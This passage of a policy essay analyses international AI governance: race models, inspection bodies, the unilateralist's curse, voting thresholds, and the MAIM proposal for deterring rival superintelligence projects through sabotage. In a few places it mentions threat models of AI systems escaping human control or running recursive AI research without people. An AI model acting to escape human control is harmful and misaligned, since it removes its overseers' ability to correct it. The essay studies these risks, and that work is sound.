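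| IPCC | Existing climate research | Scientists, with governments approving the summaries | None |
| Chemical weapons inspectors | Declarations, records and visits to sites | Inspectors, who report to the member states | The treaty bans the weapons, and the inspectors check compliance |

Legal access would solve part of the secrecy problem, because the inspected state could no longer choose what the body saw. But the body might have to judge whether an AI system that nobody has yet built would be safe. That is harder than the job of chemical weapons inspectors, who only have to find out whether a state has weapons that governments had already decided were unacceptable. With full access to every laboratory, the body could count chips and repeat tests, but it would still depend on an immature science to predict what a more capable system would do.

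Inspections could help most where governments agree on a limit in advance, such as a maximum size for training runs. Inspectors would then check only whether states had kept to the limit, because governments would already have judged the risk when they set it. An assessment body could separately advise on when to change the limit, which would give inspectors less reason to argue about how dangerous AI is.

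### Whether better information could make a race worse

Sharing information might also do harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its system works. Otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone.

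A team gets 1 if its own system succeeds and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that capability counts for much more than the speed gained by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues derive formulas for the risk when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. For two teams the formulas give these results:

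| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Disaster risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know whether they are ahead, because a team that might already be winning has less reason to gamble. Developers today know a good deal about their own systems, though, so the last two columns are the realistic comparison.

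When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take the largest risks, and the danger is greatest if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever its rival is close behind. Publishing capabilities therefore raises the risk when enmity is high or capability matters a great deal, but lowers it when enmity is moderate and capability matters little.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Their model of two states adds a measure of decisiveness, m, which determines how far a lead improves a state's chance of winning:

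Chance that state 1 wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores, and e is the constant 2.718, not enmity. A state that leads by 0.1 has a 65% chance of winning when m is 6 and 95% when m is 30. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues describe.

When capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that even a small lead is likely to win. In their worked example, with high enmity, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private when decisiveness, m, is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Decisiveness is also dangerous in itself, because cutting corners then does more to improve a state's chance of winning.

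They illustrate each combination with a historical case:

| | States close in capability | States far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear programme: lower risk | US–Soviet missile race: higher risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race: higher risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: lower risk |

The missile race shows what can happen when a state wrongly believes it is behind. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But the American total passed 1,000 by 1965, so correcting the mistake did not end the build-up. The examples show how the mechanism could work, but they are a weak test of it because there is only one case for each combination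 and the cases differ in many other ways.

In both models, "information" means knowledge of who is ahead. Every state already knows how its choice of safety affects the chance of disaster, so neither model shows what happens when a state learns that a technology is more dangerous than it had thought. The models give a reason to be careful about publishing a ranking of national capabilities, especially if two states are close and both expect a small lead to decide the race, but they give no reason to keep safety research secret.

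Sacks's response to the Kimi K3 test only partly fits the models. The test showed a large gap, which calmed Sacks, an American official, as Emery-Xu and colleagues would expect. But in their model a state that is safely ahead uses its lead to invest in safety, whereas Sacks cited the lead to argue for light regulation. If a later test showed that the gap had almost closed, publishing that result could increase the pressure to hurry.

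An assessment body could try to publish findings about danger while keeping comparisons between countries confidential. It might announce that models above a certain level need stronger safeguards without saying which country's models had reached that level. This would be hard to do for cyberattacks, because a model's score on a cyberattack test measures how much harm the model could do. A rival government could use the same score to work out how far behind it is.

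## When one state can block what others judge worth building

Any rule that lets states stop one another creates the opposite danger. If a step needs every state's consent, the most pessimistic state decides for all of them, and the group passes up too many good steps. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling" and treat it as the same curse in reverse.

A naive state refuses consent whenever its own estimate is negative. If the step's true value, V*, is positive, the chance that at least one of N states blocks it by mistake is

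P(blocked) = 1 − (1 − F(−V*))^N

When a step is worth +1, at least one of two naive states blocks it 29% of the time, and at least one of five does so 58% of the time. These figures match the earlier ones for a step worth −1 that any one state can take, because the bell curve is symmetrical.

In return, when five states must all agree, they take a step worth −1 only about once in 10,000 cases. If steps worth +1 and −1 are equally common, then on average unanimity does exactly as well as letting any one state act alone, and both rules do worse than a majority vote.

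The remedy is also reversed, so a rational state about to refuse should ask why all the others agreed and trust its own unfavorable estimate less. With five states, the best rule is for each to refuse only when its estimate is below −1.13. They then block a step worth +1 only 8% of the time and allow a step worth −1 about 5% of the time.

A mistaken refusal is easier to correct than a mistaken action, because the other states can ask again. If five naive states judged the same good step each year with new, independent errors, the chance that it was still blocked would be 58% after the first year, 33% after the second and 19% after the third. Real governments would repeat much of the previous year's error, so the delay could last far longer.

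### Vetoes and treaties

Bostrom and colleagues' main political example is the UN Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto any non-procedural resolution. In the council's early years, the Soviet Union often vetoed new members' admission to the UN. More recently, the United States has vetoed resolutions criticising Israel, and Russia and China have vetoed resolutions on Syria.

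Many of these vetoes presumably served national interests, so agreement on the facts would not have prevented them. Others may have come from honest disagreement about what a resolution would achieve. In 2011 the United States vetoed a draft condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that the resolution would hinder peace talks. If that was the real reason, the American government shared the other members' goal but was more pessimistic about whether the resolution would advance it. But a government protecting an ally would probably have given the same reason, so the stated reason is weak evidence of honest disagreement.

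Whether a veto makes states more cautious about AI depends on what happens when they fail to agree. Under a treaty that already limits training runs, a veto over raising the limits favors the state most worried about AI and can lead to too little building. No such treaty exists, so the current default is that states and companies may build. If a treaty to pause development takes effect only once every capable state has ratified it, the state least worried about AI can block the pause, which can lead to too much building.

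### Sabotage as a veto

States can also block a project without a treaty, by sabotaging it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other would strike back. Under MAIM, states would act before the system they fear is finished, rather than in retaliation for an attack.

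The case for MAIM starts from the claim that states would do this anyway. A rival with the only superintelligence might invent weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, or might lose control of the system. Other states would see either as a threat to their survival. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that these states also have the means to interfere, because frontier AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide or bury, the laboratories' security is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.

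Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want to make the threat orderly. States would tell one another which projects they would not tolerate, and use covert sabotage or cyberattacks before considering missile strikes. They would place data centres far from cities, leave them open to disruption, and gradually replace spying with inspections. The clearest red line would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would delay superintelligence for some years, until states could build a more stable arrangement based on verification.

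#### Who would decide under MAIM

If any capable state can stop a project it fears, the most alarmed state decides for everyone. More states can probably stop a frontier AI project than can build one. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

How often alarmed states would stop a good project depends on how alarmed a state must be before it acts. Suppose five rivals can each sabotage a project, their errors in judging it are independent and of the usual size, and sabotage always works.

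| When each rival sabotages the project | Chance that at least one stops a project worth +1 | Chance that at least one stops a project worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Its estimate is below 0 | 58% | 99.99% |
| Its estimate is below −1, because it fears retaliation | 11% | 97% |
| Its estimate is below +1, because it fears missing a real threat | 97% | almost 100% |

The second row provides the best argument for MAIM in terms of the curse. Fear of retaliation makes each rival tolerate projects it only mildly dislikes, much as a rational state would discount its own pessimism. The rivals would still stop nearly every project worth −1 that an over-optimistic government started.

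AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives reasons to expect something closer to the third row. A state that sees a rival stockpiling chips might conclude that the rival is rushing towards superintelligence when it is only preparing a national cloud service. A state that counts chips could also miss a better algorithm, as many American officials did before DeepSeek released R1. If missing a real threat means permanent subjection, a frightened government will prefer to risk attacking by mistake, and a rival that knows this has a reason to attack first.

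Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that states would misjudge one another with or without MAIM. Agreed red lines and inspections would reduce the mistakes. That answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but the benefit depends on inspections, and states would have to survive a period of mutual threats before they had them. MIRI, the nonprofit that drafted the agreement on superintelligence described earlier, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the plan is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when a rival has crossed the line that would justify the threat.

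#### Fear of error and fear of domination

The table assumes that the rivals care about the project's value to everyone. Fear of losing control of an AI system fits that assumption, since the harm would reach every country, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a builder's allies to be alarmed. Fear of domination doesn't fit, because China and the United States could agree on every fact about an American superintelligence, including that Americans would keep it under control, and China would still have a reason to stop it that more accurate estimates would not remove.

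Reassurance might dissuade a rival from starting a preventive conflict. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leading state that tries to convince a fearful rival that it would not use a decisive advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. The rival sees the leader's signal and then chooses whether to start a conflict. This reverses an older model in which a defender tries to show that it is willing to fight. A leader planning to exploit its advantage would also like to look restrained, so the signal has to be one that such a leader would give up too much by sending.

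#### Whether sabotage would work

Sabotage may not give a state a lasting veto over another state's project. MIRI argues that most attacks would delay a project without ending it. Developers who find damage in a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm built to destroy centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached. In two war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept building, but more slowly. MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which are easier to monitor.

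Threats of heavier attacks are hard to believe. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls that he and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, objected that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's soil without using nuclear weapons. They also warned that MAIM could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", because nobody would know when the critical moment had come.

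Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. But a similarly vague threat might also protect American data centres, and so deter the sabotage on which MAIM relies.

If defences against cyberattacks and covert sabotage improve, states may have only missiles left for stopping a rival's project, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls a dangerously unstable situation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful, because states can deliberately improve their ability to monitor and disrupt rival projects. Each state would then have to leave its own most valuable industry open to attack for as long as the arrangement lasted.

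Mazarr, by contrast, proposes that the United States and China pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they disperse and protect their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, so that no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making the AI industry more resilient.

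Resilience stops the most alarmed state from vetoing a project, but it also lets the most optimistic builder decide again whether to go ahead. If a single project could cause a worldwide catastrophe, protected data centres would make it harder for anyone to stop a government that had misjudged the danger. The choice between MAIM and resilience therefore depends partly on whether it is worse to let a dangerous project proceed or to block a worthwhile one. Mutual blocking is also wasteful. In the geoengineering experiments, players who could cancel one another's efforts reached nearly the ideal level on average but wasted most of the possible gains.

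### Whether acting alone has mostly done good

Someone could also accept the mathematics but doubt that people who act alone should be restrained. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle of conformity might fail a "backtest", because much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries and it isn't clear that the world would have been better off if everyone had always followed the principle. The 2013 working paper used Galileo as an example. The principle might imply that he should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun.

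The published article drops Galileo but keeps Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which an imagined vote among the officials with access would have ruled out. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who tried to make his colleagues wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. It also names Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Petrov's case supports a narrower conclusion than the others do. Because he held back, it supports letting one person stop a dangerous step but gives little reason to let one person take one.

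The essay argues that the pressures against acting alone are permanent. People copy those around them and stay loyal to their group, and institutions punish dissenters with anything from lost promotions to execution. A general rule of deference would add to caution that is already excessive, so those who want to stop something should have to show what specific harm it would do.

The model supports part of this. Suppose social pressure has already made five people as cautious as they should be, so that each acts only on an estimate above 1.13. None of them would take a step worth +1 about 5% of the time. If they then learned about the curse and doubled their threshold, they would be correcting for it twice and would miss that step 58% of the time, which is as bad as ignoring the curse.

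#### Remembered successes

Bostrom and colleagues first reply that history may be a biased sample. People may remember lone actors who succeeded and forget the many who failed, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. This weakens the objection less than it seems to. If nine failures each did 1 unit of harm and one success did 10 units of good, most acts would have been mistakes but the total would still be positive. Nobody has added up the sizes of the gains and losses, which would be necessary to show that acting alone did net harm.

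Some of the famous cases also fall outside the argument. One commenter on the essay points out that many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. They may have kept silent to protect themselves, in which case their silence told Ellsberg little about the public interest. Galileo and the Church had different standards of what was good. These cases show that people should not defer to a group whose members have other aims, but not that one well-meaning judge should overrule many others with the same aim and equally good evidence.

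#### Other pressures

The second reply is that acting alone may have done more good than harm, because the curse can offset excessive deference. The curse can still be worth correcting where there is no such excess.

So the question for each field is how strong the opposing pressures are now. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that they have weakened in science since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win prizes and reputations for being original and first. Frontier AI is similar, because companies and governments expect to profit from being first, and neither the US nor the Chinese government faces an authority that could punish it for disagreeing with the rest of the world. But an official in either government who wants to stop a project may face all the pressures the essay describes, which would worsen the group's bias towards going ahead.

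#### Steps the world could not survive

Past gains are also weak evidence about steps that could end in an irreversible global disaster. Nearly all the lone actions in the historical record could do only limited damage, so later generations could recover from the bad ones and keep the benefits of the good ones. Nobody could look back on a mistake that destroyed civilization, so we would observe an unbroken record of survival whether such steps had been very safe or people had merely been lucky. For most of history, nobody even had the means to take such a step.

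Commenters on the essay dispute whether the present differs so much from the past. One argues that acting alone may be good at first and then suddenly stop being good, because earlier inventors mostly affected when a technology arrived. In this commenter's example, somebody else would have built the machine gun slightly later if its inventor had not. Another replies that people in every age could have claimed to face unprecedented danger, and that bronze, gunpowder and the printing press all upset the existing order without producing a disaster on that scale.

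That reply is a fair warning against treating every new AI model as a threat to humanity. Most AI products resemble earlier inventions, and their makers should be free to try things that others think foolish. The reply is much weaker for a system that might escape human control everywhere at once, because success with gunpowder is no evidence about that risk. The historical record supports a presumption in favor of independent action only where people can contain the failures.

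### Weighing harmful action against harmful delay

How many states should have to agree depends on how much worse it is to take a harmful step than to miss a good one. Suppose five states vote on a system that is equally likely to be good or harmful. Each judges correctly 84% of the time, whatever the stakes, and their errors are independent. Wrongly holding back causes a loss of 1. The table shows the average loss per decision for three sizes of loss from wrongly going ahead.

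| Votes needed out of five | Loss if wrongly going ahead costs 1 | Loss if it costs 20 | Loss if it costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 5.8 | 58 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 3 | **0.03** | 0.33 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.09 | **0.12** | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.29 | **0.30** |

A simple majority is best when wrongly going ahead and wrongly holding back are equally bad. When wrongly going ahead is twenty times as bad, four of the five states should have to agree, and when it is two hundred times as bad, all five should. If wrongly holding back were twenty times as bad, as it might be for sharing a defence against an attack already underway, two votes would be enough.

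Each favorable vote multiplies the odds that the system is good by about 5.3, and each unfavorable vote divides them by the same amount. A vote of three to two in favor has a net effect of one favorable vote, so the odds are 5.3 to 1. Four to one makes them about 149 to 1, and five to none about 4,200 to 1. The states should go ahead only if the odds are higher than the ratio of the harm from a catastrophe to the loss from a missed benefit. If a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as a missed benefit, even a unanimous vote would not be enough.

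Votes provide less evidence when governments share the same errors. If all five governments relied entirely on the same flawed test, five favorable votes would carry no more information than one. The odds that the step is beneficial would be 5.3 to 1, too low to justify taking it if a mistake would do twenty times as much harm as a success would do good.

If four of five states must approve a step, two worried states can block it but one cannot. Sabotage lets any one state block it, which is like requiring all five to agree. By the same arithmetic, with independent judgments of this quality, requiring unanimity is right only when wrongly going ahead is at least 149 times as bad as wrongly holding back, before counting the risk that the sabotage itself starts a war.
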